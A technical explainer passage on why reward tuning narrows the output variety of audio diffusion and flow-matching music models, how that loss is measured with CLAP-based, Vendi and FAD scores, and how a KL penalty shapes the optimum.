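# Keeping variety when audio diffusion models are tuned for reward

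## Why reward tuning narrows what an audio diffusion model produces

An audio diffusion model is a neural network that generates sound by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, usually guided by a text prompt. Developers first train a base model to imitate a large collection of recordings, including dull and badly recorded ones. Many developers therefore add a second stage called reward tuning, in which they have the model generate clips, score them with an automatic measure of quality or fit to the prompt, and adjust the model to raise the scores.

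Listeners often prefer the tuned model, but its outputs tend to be more alike. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin et al., 2024), a study of reward tuning for music, points out that "upbeat workout music" can reasonably mean a retro guitar solo or a techno-pop beat. A base model may produce both, but after tuning, the same prompt may produce the techno beat nearly every time. Researchers call this concentration on a few kinds of output mode collapse. It can happen even when every score is right and nothing else in the system is wrong, because it follows from maximising an average score.

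### From noise and a prompt to a clip

One second of mono audio at the usual sampling rate holds 44,100 numbers, which is a lot to generate directly, so most audio diffusion models work on a compressed description called a latent. An encoder turns a waveform into a latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into sound. For example, the music model that *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) tunes on a range of rewards produces 32-second clips of about 1.4 million samples. Its encoder reduces each clip to 1,836 vectors of 32 numbers, or roughly 59,000 numbers.

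Training takes the latent $h_0$ of a real recording and mixes it with random Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

$$h_t = \alpha_t h_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$$

The two coefficients set how much of the recording and how much noise the mixture contains. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and a numerical encoding of the caption, and it has to estimate the noise. Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise to remove and the sampler removes a little of it. The model of Bai and colleagues repeats this step 40 times. The decoder then turns the clean latent into a clip.

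Flow matching is closely related to diffusion. The network learns a velocity, the direction and speed at which a noisy latent should move to reach a clean one, and the sampler follows that velocity from noise to music. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) places both methods in one family because both learn a field of movements over the latent space.

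With the standard flow-matching sampler and many diffusion samplers, the same prompt and starting noise always produce the same clip, so all the variety among clips from one prompt comes from the starting noise. A collapsed model turns very different starting noises into nearly the same clip.

Some variety has usually gone before any reward enters. Nearly every text-to-audio system uses classifier-free guidance, a way of making the output follow the prompt more closely. At each step the network makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

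$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_{\text{no prompt}} + w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \varepsilon_{\text{no prompt}})$$

With $w = 1$ the formula gives the plain prompted estimate. A larger $w$ pushes the sampler past that estimate in the direction of the prompt, so more of the clips are ones that match the prompt most recognisably. If techno is the more typical workout music in the training data, guidance favours techno. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe this as trading diversity for adherence to the prompt, but they don't measure it. If a tuned model and its base are compared at different guidance settings, the effects of tuning and guidance will be mixed together.

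### What the usual rewards score

Three rewards are common in music work. They are the CLAP score, predicted aesthetics and per-song Fréchet audio distance (FAD). The CLAP model maps audio and text into one embedding space and places a recording near a description that fits it. The CLAP score is the cosine similarity between a clip and its prompt in that space. Predicted aesthetics estimates how listeners would rate a clip. Bai and colleagues built their predictor from 2,301 ratings that 63 people gave to 1,676 generated clips, on a scale from 1 to 5. Per-song FAD cuts a clip into chunks, embeds each chunk, and measures how far the statistics of the chunks are from those of a reference collection, so a lower value is better.

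None of these closely tracks human taste. Bai and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.194 between CLAP scores and human ratings in their data. But it matters more for variety that all three rate each clip separately, so a clip gets the same score whether it is the only one of its kind or the hundredth copy.

### Three ways to train on a reward

The oldest route borrows policy gradients from reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. Each denoising step counts as an action, the reward arrives when the clip is finished, and the update raises the probability of the steps that led to good clips. The version now most common is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It generates a group of clips from one prompt and gives clip $i$ an advantage

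$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the rewards in the group. Steps that led to clips with a positive advantage become more probable, and the rest less. A deterministic flow-matching sampler offers no step probabilities to adjust, so Flow-GRPO, the adaptation for flow models, adds a little random noise at every step in a way that leaves the overall distribution of latents unchanged. *Resonate* (2026) applies it to text-to-audio generation, with large audio language models supplying the feedback.

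A second approach trains on better and worse samples instead of using step probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to raise the likelihood of the preferred item in a pair, relative to the base model, and to lower that of the other. Diffusion models cannot compute these likelihoods directly, so Diffusion-DPO adds noise to both clips and measures how well the model removes it. Training then pushes the model to improve on the base model's denoising more for the better clip than for the worse one. Diffusion-KTO needs no pairs, only a set of good clips and a set of bad ones. Bai and colleagues tried both losses on music with the aesthetics reward. DPO trained more stably, while KTO improved faster and worked better with pairs from the same prompt than with unpaired clips. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) builds pairs by ranking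 clips with a CLAP scorer instead of using human judgements.

The last and most direct route works when the reward is itself a neural network. Training can then calculate how the score changes with each of the generator's weights and adjust them to raise it. This calculation runs backwards through the denoising steps and takes a lot of memory, so practical methods shorten it. DRaFT, an image method, goes back through only the last few steps and trains a small set of added weights. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, note that this route needs far fewer samples than policy gradients. It also needs a reward with well-behaved gradients. FAD with a large encoder often lacks them, which is one reason Bai and colleagues chose to learn from good and bad sets.

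### Why the best average comes from a single clip

Stripped of their machinery, these methods push the same quantity upwards. For a prompt $c$ it is the expected reward,

$$J = \sum_x p(x \mid c)\, r(x, c)$$

that is, the score of each possible clip $x$ weighted by how often the model produces it. The weights add up to one. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it reaches the largest term only when all the weight sits there.

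Suppose the workout prompt has only two possible clips, a guitar solo that scores 0.80 and a techno beat that scores 0.79. Suppose also that the scores are perfectly accurate, so listeners do like the guitar solo slightly more. A model that generates each clip half the time averages 0.795, and one that generates only the guitar solo averages 0.80. Hardly anyone would give up one of the two clips for a gain of 0.005, but $J$ is still highest when the model never generates techno.

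Jena and colleagues prove that if the model can take any distribution, the one that maximises expected reward is a point mass, which puts all its probability on the single best sample. They contrast this with the view of the DRaFT developers, who attributed collapse to deficient rewards and tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the reward during training. By Jena and colleagues' argument, dropout cannot help, because a reward with dropout still has a single best sample.

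The result assumes that one sample is strictly best. If guitar and techno both scored exactly 0.80, every mixture of the two would also score 0.80. The objective doesn't reward variety, so keeping both would score no higher than dropping one.

A real network cannot represent every distribution, and developers stop training long before the limit. The proof therefore shows the direction in which tuning pushes a model, but only experiments can show how far the model moves. The clearest experiments are on images. Jena and colleagues generated pictures of an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn from the same six random seeds before and after DRaFT tuning. The base model varied the pose and background, while the tuned model produced six nearly identical pictures. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked an image model through GRPO training and found that the region covered by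 its outputs shrank steadily.

Some training methods speed up this narrowing. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. In a group of two, rewards of 0.80 and 0.79 give advantages of +1 and −1, just as 0.90 and 0.10 would, so a difference that a listener would barely notice gets as much weight in training as a large one.

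Liu and colleagues stress that an on-policy method, which learns from the current model's own samples, gets no signal about what the model has stopped producing. If techno has fallen to 2% of the clips for the workout prompt, a group of eight contains no techno about 85% of the time. Training on those groups cannot reward techno, however good a techno clip would have been.

Jena and colleagues report that an image model's early denoising steps determine what kind of picture appears, while the late ones fill in detail. *FlowGRPO for Vocal Separation* (2026) cites a finding that exploration in the early steps affects the final reward much more than exploration in the late ones. If audio models behave the same way, reward tuning has the most influence on the steps that decide between guitar and techno, which adds to the narrowing.

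Some methods tie the tuned model to the base model, which makes the optimum a spread of clips rather than a point mass. Diffusion-DPO includes the base model in its loss, and policy-gradient methods usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the tuned model moves away from the base model. The weight on either term controls how much the optimum spreads, and as the weight goes to zero, the optimum returns to the point mass.

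### Collapse is not reward hacking

Reward hacking is a rise in the reward without a rise in the quality that the reward was meant to measure, so it requires a gap between the two. Mode collapse can occur without one, as the guitar example shows. Papers use the terms inconsistently. Jena and colleagues call the collapse itself "reward hacking", whereas *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a survey by Liu, He and Li (2026), treats the two separately and attributes collapse to reward models that favour certain styles. This explanation is compatible with the point-mass argument, because the objective ensures that few styles survive and the reward model's bias determines which ones.

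*MusicRL* offers a fairly clear case of reward hacking in music. It starts from MusicLM, which generates audio as a sequence of discrete tokens and is not a diffusion model. Tuning MusicLM on a predictor of acoustic quality alone raised the predicted quality from 3.5 to 4.6 on a five-point scale. After 10,000 steps, however, a separate model trained on user preferences began to score the clips lower, which *MusicRL* reports as a sign of over-optimisation. The preference model's scores are weak evidence by themselves, since it picks the clip that users preferred only 60% of the time. Still, diverging scores are a sign of hacking, which can happen even when the clips remain as varied as before.

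Loss of variety is also different from loss of quality, since a collapsed model may return an excellent recording every time and a varied model may return a lot of noise and distortion. Optimisation noise can also reduce variety. GRPO estimates its updates from small groups, so an unlucky run of draws can make a style less likely for reasons unrelated to its score. If this were the cause, repeating the training with other random seeds should sometimes favour a different style. Chance is a poor explanation when every run drifts towards the same few sounds.

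These problems need different remedies. A better reward model may fix reward hacking, and larger groups reduce noise, but neither removes the tendency to converge on a single clip.

### Within one prompt and across prompts

Variety comes in two kinds, and a model can lose one while keeping the other. Within-prompt variety is how much clips differ when they come from the same prompt but different starting noise. For example, ten clips of "upbeat workout music" might include some with guitars and some with synthesisers. Across-prompt variety is how much clips from different prompts differ. It is low if, for example, prompts for workout music and a slow piano piece both produce the same glossy drum sound.

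The point-mass argument applies to each prompt separately, so on its own it predicts a loss of only the first kind of variety. Whether the second kind is also lost depends on the reward. A CLAP score compares the clip with its prompt, and the best clip for "slow piano" will not be the best clip for "techno". The aesthetics predictor of Bai and colleagues does not take the prompt as input, and per-song FAD against a fixed collection ignores it too. With rewards like these, the same clip scores highest for every prompt, and in the limit the model would generate only that clip. Actual training stops well short of this. When Bai and colleagues tuned on aesthetics alone, the tuned model still beat the base model on CLAP score for 52.2% of prompts, so its clips matched their prompts about as well as before. However, a model's clips can match their prompts this well and still have become more alike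 across prompts.

People who use a music generator often run the same prompt twice to get the first kind of variety. The public version of MusicLM offered two clips for each prompt and let the user pick the better one, a choice that is worth little if the clips are nearly identical. A reward model can't make that choice for the user either. Cideron and colleagues found that the clip with the higher score was the one the user had picked in 51.6% of cases when scored for text match and 53.3% when scored for acoustic quality, where chance would give 50%. People also disagree with each other. When members of the team judged 156 of the pairs themselves, they agreed with the recorded choice in only 60% of cases. With tastes this different, a model that produces only the majority's favourite will disappoint a large minority of users.

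More variety is not always better. Cideron and colleagues want variety in things like melody and performance, but they also want musicality and fit to the prompt to stay high. How much variety is useful depends on the task. Separating a voice from a finished song has one right answer, so the user wants a narrow output. In synthetic speech the words are given, and often the speaker too, which leaves intonation and timing, and a railway announcement hardly needs even those to vary. Sound effects probably fall in the middle. A game that plays the same footstep a thousand times sounds mechanical, but small differences between the steps are enough to fix it, without any change in style. A short music prompt leaves the most open because it seldom specifies the melody, the instruments and the arrangement all at once, and two people who type the same words may have quite different pieces in mind.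 This ordering is a judgement based on the tasks, not a measured result, and an audiobook narrator might put speech much higher.

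## Measuring variety, and what audio studies have found

To measure variety, researchers usually run each clip through an encoder such as CLAP, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Clips that sound alike should have similar embeddings, so researchers can compare thousands of clips by calculating the distances between embeddings instead of listening. The common measures differ mainly in which clips they compare, and some cannot detect when a model returns the same clip every time for a given prompt.

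### Distance between clips from one prompt

The plainest measure of within-prompt variety comes from a study of speed. Novack, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Text-to-Audio Generation with Adversarial Post-Training*, retrained a flow model for sound effects and loops so that it needs only a few generation steps. Similar speed-ups had made image models less varied, and they found no existing metric that would check this among clips from the same prompt. They therefore proposed one, the CLAP Conditional Diversity Score. For a prompt $c$ with $n$ clips, it averages the cosine distance over all pairs:

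$$D(c) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - e_i \cdot e_j\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the CLAP embedding of clip $i$, scaled to length one. The score is the mean of $D(c)$ over many prompts. It is zero when all the clips for each prompt are identical, and it rises as the clips' embeddings grow further apart. Novack and colleagues generated 24 clips for each of 203 prompts from AudioCaps, a collection of captioned everyday sounds, which makes 276 pairs per prompt.

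They also had 14 listeners rate diversity from 1 (identical) to 5 (diverse). For this test they added loose prompts such as "water" and "fire crackling", which allow more varied outputs than "latin funk drumset 115 BPM". They report that their method keeps far more variety than earlier ways of speeding up generation.

The score reflects only the differences between clips that CLAP represents. CLAP learned from recordings paired with descriptions, so it mostly separates clips that people would describe differently. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* adds a second encoder to its reward model because encoders trained on text tend to under-represent pitch, harmony, rhythm and timbre. Ten guitar solos with different melodies may lie close together in CLAP's space. If a model begins to repeat one melody, its score may therefore fall very little, although any listener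 would notice the repetition.

### Counting the distinct clips

A mean distance doesn't show how many kinds of clip a set contains. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced a measure that does, and its result reads as the effective number of distinct items. The calculation starts with a table $K$ of similarities between all $n$ clips, with 1 on the diagonal. Cosine similarity between embeddings is a common choice. The next step divides the table by $n$ and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. The score is their exponentiated entropy:

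$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

where $0 \log 0$ counts as zero. The eigenvalues have a simple meaning when the clips fall into clean groups, identical inside each group and with zero similarity between groups. Each non-zero eigenvalue is then the share of the clips that belongs to one group. Entropy measures how evenly the set is spread over the groups, and the exponential turns it back into a count.

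The formula uses $K/n$ because the shares have to add up to one. *VendiRL* (2025), which applies the score to reinforcement learning, points out that the entropy is well defined only after this division. Without it, four identical clips would have eigenvalues of 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the formula would return about 0.004 instead of 1.

Four clips are enough to see how the score behaves:

| Four clips | Eigenvalues of $K/4$ | Vendi score | Mean pairwise distance |
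|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three alike, one orthogonal to them | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Two orthogonal pairs | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Every pair with similarity 1/3 | 0.5, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 | 3.46 | 0.67 |
| All orthogonal | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 1 |

A model that has only two workout tracks left and alternates between them could produce four clips that form two identical pairs, with zero similarity between the pairs. Their mean pairwise distance is 0.67, the same as for four different clips with a similarity of 1/3 between any two. The Vendi score is 2 for the pairs and 3.46 for the four different clips.

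Clips from one prompt are similar, so real Vendi scores are much lower than the number of clips. If every pair among four clips has a similarity of 0.8, the score is 1.80, and at 0.9 it is 1.42. The score cannot exceed $n$, the number of clips, so scores for 24 clips and 100 clips are not comparable. A Vendi score is mainly useful for comparison with another computed with the same encoder and number of clips.

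*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores that differ in a number called the order. Lower orders give rare items more weight, and the ordinary score has order 1. If a base model's outputs for the workout prompt are half guitar and half techno, and the two have zero similarity, the score is 2 at every order. If tuning shifts the split to 90% techno, the score falls only to 1.90 at order 0.1, but to 1.38 at order 1 and 1.11 at infinite order. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for measuring duplication. Both are useful during reward tuning, because the infinite-order score falls early, when one style starts to dominate, and a low-order score falls mostly when the minority style is about to disappear.

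### Distance from a reference collection

Audio papers report FAD far more often than either of these scores. It summarises the generated embeddings by their mean $\mu_g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$, does the same for a reference collection, and combines the differences:

$$\text{FAD} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2\left(\Sigma_g^{1/2}\, \Sigma_r\, \Sigma_g^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

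The first term grows when the average generated clip differs from the average reference clip, and the second when the spread differs. If the embedding is a single number, the formula reduces to $(\mu_g - \mu_r)^2 + (\sigma_g - \sigma_r)^2$. If the reference collection has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a model with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 has a FAD of 0.25. A model with mean 0 has the same FAD if its standard deviation is 0.5, which is half the reference's spread, or 1.5, which makes it more varied than the reference.

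*CLIPSonic* (2023), a study of sound generation from unlabelled video, treats FAD as a joint measure of quality and diversity. This is fair, but the total score doesn't show how much each contributes. Authors could easily separate them by reporting FAD's two terms, along with the trace of each covariance matrix to show whether the spread has shrunk or grown. None of the reward-tuning papers below does so.

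### Why one clip per prompt is not enough

FAD and the Vendi score are usually computed on a set with one clip per prompt. Suppose a tuned model always returns the same clip for a given prompt, and that clip is a random draw from the base model's outputs for that prompt. The model would have lost all variety within each prompt, but a test set with one clip per prompt would have the same statistics as before, so FAD and the Vendi score would change only by chance.

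The arithmetic behind this is short. The total spread of a model's clips, measured by the trace of the covariance, is a sum of two parts:

$$\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma = \mathbb{E}_c\left[\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_c\right] + \operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Cov}_c(\mu_c)$$

The first part is the average spread within a prompt, and the second is the spread between the prompts' average clips. With embeddings of length one, the CLAP Conditional Diversity Score estimates exactly the first part. In the imagined collapse, the first part drops to zero and the second grows by the same amount, so the total doesn't change.

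Generating several clips per prompt makes it possible to measure variety within prompts, as long as each prompt gets its own score. Pooling all the clips into one score can hide a loss of variety within prompts when the spread between prompts is large. Bai and colleagues report a Vendi score for their tuned music models, but they evaluate with one clip for each of 2,185 prompts, so the score measures only variety across prompts. They derive the starting noise from the prompt, which makes for a clean comparison because every model gets the same noise.

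### Noise, encoders and loudness

A burst of static, a glitch or a silent clip lies far from everything else in the embedding space, so a model that fails in unpredictable ways can get a higher diversity score than one that produces good audio. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends reporting a quality metric alongside the diversity score, which at least makes such failures visible.

The encoder matters just as much, because changing it can reverse which model scores better. Bai and colleagues tuned one model to lower its dataset FAD (the FAD of a whole set of clips, not of a single clip), computing the embeddings with their own diffusion system's encoder. They then drew 1,000 random subsets of 40 clips. With that encoder, the tuned model had a lower FAD than the base model in 70.5% of the subsets. With CLAP, on the same audio and with the same reference collection, it had a lower FAD in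 1.0%.

Part of the disagreement may come from how each encoder divides a clip. CLAP processes ten seconds at a time and produces nine long vectors per clip, while the diffusion encoder produces 1,836 short ones. If an analyst pools all these vectors, the spread includes changes within a clip, such as the step from a quiet introduction to a loud chorus. Clips that all follow the same quiet-to-loud plan would then look varied. Averaging each clip's vectors first removes this effect but also hides differences in structure.

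Settings applied after generation also affect FAD. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* brings every clip to the same loudness, at the level that gave the lowest FAD on validation prompts. Its untuned baseline has a FAD of 0.377 under one test protocol and 0.600 under another, which uses a different reference collection and adds this processing. The final model scored 0.424 with one random seed and 0.437 with another, a gap of 0.013, which is larger than the 0.008 gained in the last two stages of the pipeline. The test used 100 prompts, and a hundred clips are too few to estimate a covariance matrix well for CLAP's 512-number embeddings, since it has more than 131,000 distinct entries.

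### A piano model that listeners preferred

The clearest report of lost variety in music comes from a symbolic model, which writes notes that other software turns into sound. In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) trained a small transformer on about 217,000 piano files in MIDI, a format that records which keys are pressed, when, and how hard. They tuned it with GRPO on an audio reward. In each round, the model received eight prompts, each containing only a time signature and a tempo, and wrote eight pieces per prompt. A sampled piano turned each piece into ten seconds of audio, and Meta Audiobox Aesthetics, a model trained on human ratings, predicted how enjoyable it was. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.04$ kept the model near its starting point. The run took 200 rounds and 50 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

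Fourteen people from a computer science department then rated 30 excerpts each, half from the base model and half from the tuned one, on a scale from 1 to 10. After allowing for differences between listeners and between excerpts, Jonason and colleagues estimate that tuning raised ratings by 1.22 points (p = 0.002). The group was small and unusual, but the gain is large. The tuned pieces had fewer gaps, more simultaneous notes, and a wider range of pitch and loudness.

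After tuning, each piece was in one respect more varied internally. But even this mild tuning made the pieces more alike in their number of notes, which was now concentrated around 70. Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. The base model had sometimes written almost nothing, and Jonason and colleagues had to drop four prompts from the listening data because it had produced silence for them. Those silent clips would have raised the base model's score on a diversity measure.

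Jonason and colleagues then tuned the model more aggressively, first with 1,000 rounds instead of 200, and then with 1,000 rounds and no KL penalty. The predicted enjoyment kept rising. To examine variety, they averaged the piano rolls (grids of pitch against time) of 1,000 pieces from each model. The average of a thousand unrelated pieces is a smooth blur, but if many pieces have the same notes on the same beats, those notes stand out. Distinct patterns emerged as the tuning became more aggressive, and they conclude that such tuning "destroys diversity in outputs".

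The pictures are strong evidence that the pieces had converged, since it is hard to see how else a thousand of them would share notes. But without a number, it is impossible to tell how much variety the model lost with each further point of reward, or to compare the loss with that in another system. The averages also cannot separate variety within a prompt from variety across prompts, because the prompts contain only a tempo and a time signature.

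The listening test would not have revealed the convergence either, because it covered only the 200-round model and people rated one excerpt at a time. A listener who hears one pleasant piece cannot know that the next hundred will be nearly the same. The reward model also scores each piece separately, and its scores are unreliable at the top of its range. The tuned pieces often scored above real recordings, including a Chopin waltz played by Ashkenazy (7.60 for enjoyment) and a live performance by Oscar Peterson (7.48). Jonason and colleagues consider this a flaw in the reward model.

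### Better sound and a worse FAD

For systems that generate audio directly, the evidence is less clear. In *MR-FLOWDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned flow-matching music models with DPO on three rewards: the CLAP score, the production quality predicted by Audiobox Aesthetics, and a "semantic consistency" score that measures how predictable a clip is to a model trained on music. The base model generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts, and the researchers kept pairs in which one clip beat the other on all three rewards, and by a wide margin on at least one.

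They also tested what each reward adds, on 1,000 instrumental tracks held out from training:

| Rewards used in tuning | Predicted production quality | CLAP score | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.58 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Text match | 7.80 | 0.38 | 1.04 |
| Text match, production quality | 8.33 | 0.35 | 1.99 |
| Text match, production quality, semantic consistency | 8.26 | 0.37 | 1.76 |

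With all three rewards, predicted quality rose from 7.58 to 8.26 while FAD more than doubled. On MusicCaps, a public benchmark, the same method raised a larger model's FAD from 4.96 to 11.26. People still preferred the smaller tuned model to its base model. Its win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate, with a margin of error of 12 points.

This is consistent with narrowing. The production-quality predictor does not use the prompt, so tuning on it could make all clips converge on one polished sound, which should raise FAD. The largest increase in FAD, from 1.04 to 1.99, came when this reward was added to the text reward. Tuning on the CLAP score alone, which depends on the prompt, raised FAD only slightly.

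But a shift in the average clip would produce the same table. The tuned model's clips score 0.68 points higher for quality, so their embeddings have very probably moved, but they could have moved together without getting closer to one another. MusicCaps makes such a shift look worse than it is, because some of its captions describe poor recordings. Ziv and colleagues removed those prompts from the listening test but kept them for FAD. If a model has learned to produce clean audio, its clips will move away from that part of the reference collection even if they are as varied as before.

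Another of their comparisons also suggests a shift. They trained a version of the smaller model with reward values in its prompts but without preference tuning. Its FAD on MusicCaps was 8.73, against 2.70 for the plain model and 6.47 for the fully tuned one. Conditioning on reward values alone evidently can raise FAD a lot, though it could also narrow the output, since very good clips may resemble each other more than average ones do.

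In *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*, the generator learned to add voice-like sounds when the reward model scored full mixes, because those sounds raised the reward. Its FAD against an instrumental collection was 0.515, compared with 0.337 for an otherwise identical model whose reward came from the instrumental part alone. Unwanted voices caused the difference, so it does not show whether the clips had become more alike.

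The FAD figures from Ziv and colleagues are consistent with a loss of variety but don't establish one. Checking directly would have taken little extra work, because they already had 16 clips per prompt from the base model. They could have generated 16 from the tuned model for a few hundred of the same prompts and compared the mean pairwise distance before and after tuning.

### Stopping before the collapse

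Some papers use "collapse" to mean something other than a loss of variety. In *Towards Hallucination-Free Music*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tuned a token-based model that sings the lyrics it is given but sometimes gets the words wrong. Their reward was one minus the phoneme error rate, the share of speech sounds that a recogniser finds wrong or missing. The reward rose and fell unevenly during tuning with GRPO and with PPO, an older policy-gradient method, so they kept the best version "before model collapse occurs".

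The collapse they describe is in the reward curve, so it isn't evidence of lost variety. They attribute it to a reward that gives a whole song one score without identifying where the mistakes are. They didn't measure diversity, and a model that had lost its variety could just as well keep a high reward, as happened in the piano study.

The results contain a hint of reward hacking. The GRPO run reduced the automatically measured phoneme error rate by 4.7%, but ten professional annotators gave its songs 2.18 out of 5 for following the lyrics, compared with 2.61 for the untuned model. The listed KL weight for this run was zero. The annotators heard only 20 songs per model, so the drop may be partly due to the choice of songs, but it suggests a gap between the recogniser's measurements and human judgement.

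Early stopping may well preserve some variety, since it limits how much training can change a model. But developers would have to track a variety score during training and stop when it drops. A rule based on the reward would have let the piano model keep training, because its reward was still improving while its pieces became more alike.

### How few studies measure it

Work from 2026 has not closed the gap. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* evaluates its stages by FAD, CLAP score and predicted preference. In the stage that helped most, the model generated about 630 clips, and training then gave extra weight to the best 64 and finished with a short run on those alone. One would expect this step to narrow the model's output. FAD improved from 0.468 to 0.432, so the clips moved closer to the reference collection overall, but FAD does not measure whether two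 clips from one prompt still differ.

In *MuseCritic*, Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tuned a token-based song model with GRPO, using a reward model that writes a short critique of each song before scoring it. All nine quality scores went up, most by 0.05 to 0.15 points. They tested the song model with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Each prompt therefore has only one possible song before tuning and one after, so this test could not have shown any change in within-prompt variety.

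Among these audio studies, only Novack and colleagues report a variety score for clips that share a prompt, and they were making a model faster, not tuning it on a listener reward. Jonason and colleagues show a loss of variety in pictures, and Bai and colleagues' Vendi scores measure variety across prompts. The other reward-tuning papers report only FAD or quality scores. Audio researchers therefore have good reason, from theory and image experiments, to expect within-prompt collapse, but they have hardly any direct measurements of it in their own systems.

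Measuring variety during training takes little extra compute, because GRPO already generates a group of clips for every prompt at every step. Zhuang and colleagues used groups of eight, which makes 28 pairs, and computing the mean distance over those pairs needs only one pass of an encoder over the existing clips. Logging this distance beside the reward would show how much variety the model lost with each gain in reward. A final comparison with the base model needs the same prompts, the same number of clips per prompt and the same guidance setting for both models.

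## Penalising distance from the base model

The usual defence against collapse is the KL penalty, which developers calculate by comparing the tuned model with a frozen copy of the base model. For a given prompt, training then maximises

$$J_\beta(p) = \sum_x p(x)\, r(x) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, b), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, b) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{b(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the tuned model produces clip $x$ and $b(x)$ is the probability that the base model does. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows when the tuned model often produces clips that the base model would rarely produce. The weight $\beta$ is the price of one unit of divergence, measured in units of reward.

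### The best distribution under a penalty

To find the best tuned model, define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by a factor that depends on the reward:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{b(x)\, \exp(r(x)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x b(x) \exp(r(x)/\beta)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(x) = \beta \log p^*(x) - \beta \log b(x) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels the base model's terms and leaves

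$$J_\beta(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the second is largest when $p = p^*$, so the best tuned model is $p^*$. It approaches the base model as $\beta$ grows and the point mass as $\beta$ goes to zero.

Suppose the base model responds to the prompt "relaxing background music" with solo piano 70% of the time, guitar 25% and harp 5%, and every piano clip scores 1.0, every guitar clip 1.2 and every harp clip 1.5. The last column below gives the Vendi score, assuming that clips of the same style are identical and clips of different styles have zero similarity.

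| | Piano | Guitar | Harp | Average reward | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.08 | 2.11 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 1.09 | 2.31 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1.22 | 2.99 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 1.41 | 2.05 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.50 | 1.07 |

Variety rises at first because the rarest style happens to earn the highest reward, so tuning evens out the shares. It then drops quickly. Halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 adds only 0.09 to the average reward but cuts the effective number of styles almost in half. Variety scores also don't show which styles are common. In the row for $\beta = 0.1$, the score is close to the base model's, although piano has gone from the usual result to an occasional one.

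The drop is steep because rewards enter through an exponential. For any two clips, $Z$ cancels and the odds between them are

$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \frac{b(x_1)}{b(x_2)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_1) - r(x_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the base model is equally likely to produce the guitar solo that scored 0.80 and the techno beat that scored 0.79. At $\beta = 0.04$, the optimum gives guitar 56% and techno 44%. At $\beta = 0.001$, it favours guitar by about 22,000 to 1. The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the reward. If a developer multiplies every score by ten, $\beta$ must also grow tenfold to give the same result.

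### Rare styles stay rare

If two clips have the same reward, the exponential equals one and their odds are the same as in the base model for any $\beta$. Suppose listeners like piano and harp equally, so both score 1.5, and the base model produces 14 piano clips for every harp clip. The best tuned model will keep that ratio whether the penalty is strong or weak. The penalty can preserve a rare style, but the style will become more common only if it earns a higher reward.

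A style is a large set of clips with different scores. Its share of the output changes in proportion to the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over those clips, and the best clips dominate that average when $\beta$ is small. Suppose two styles have the same mean score, but every clip in one scores the same, while scores in the other are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. At $\beta = 0.05$, the factor multiplying the second style's share is about 7.4 times the factor for the first. A weak penalty also narrows the output within each style, since only the top-scoring clips keep much weight.

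### Adding up the penalty over denoising steps

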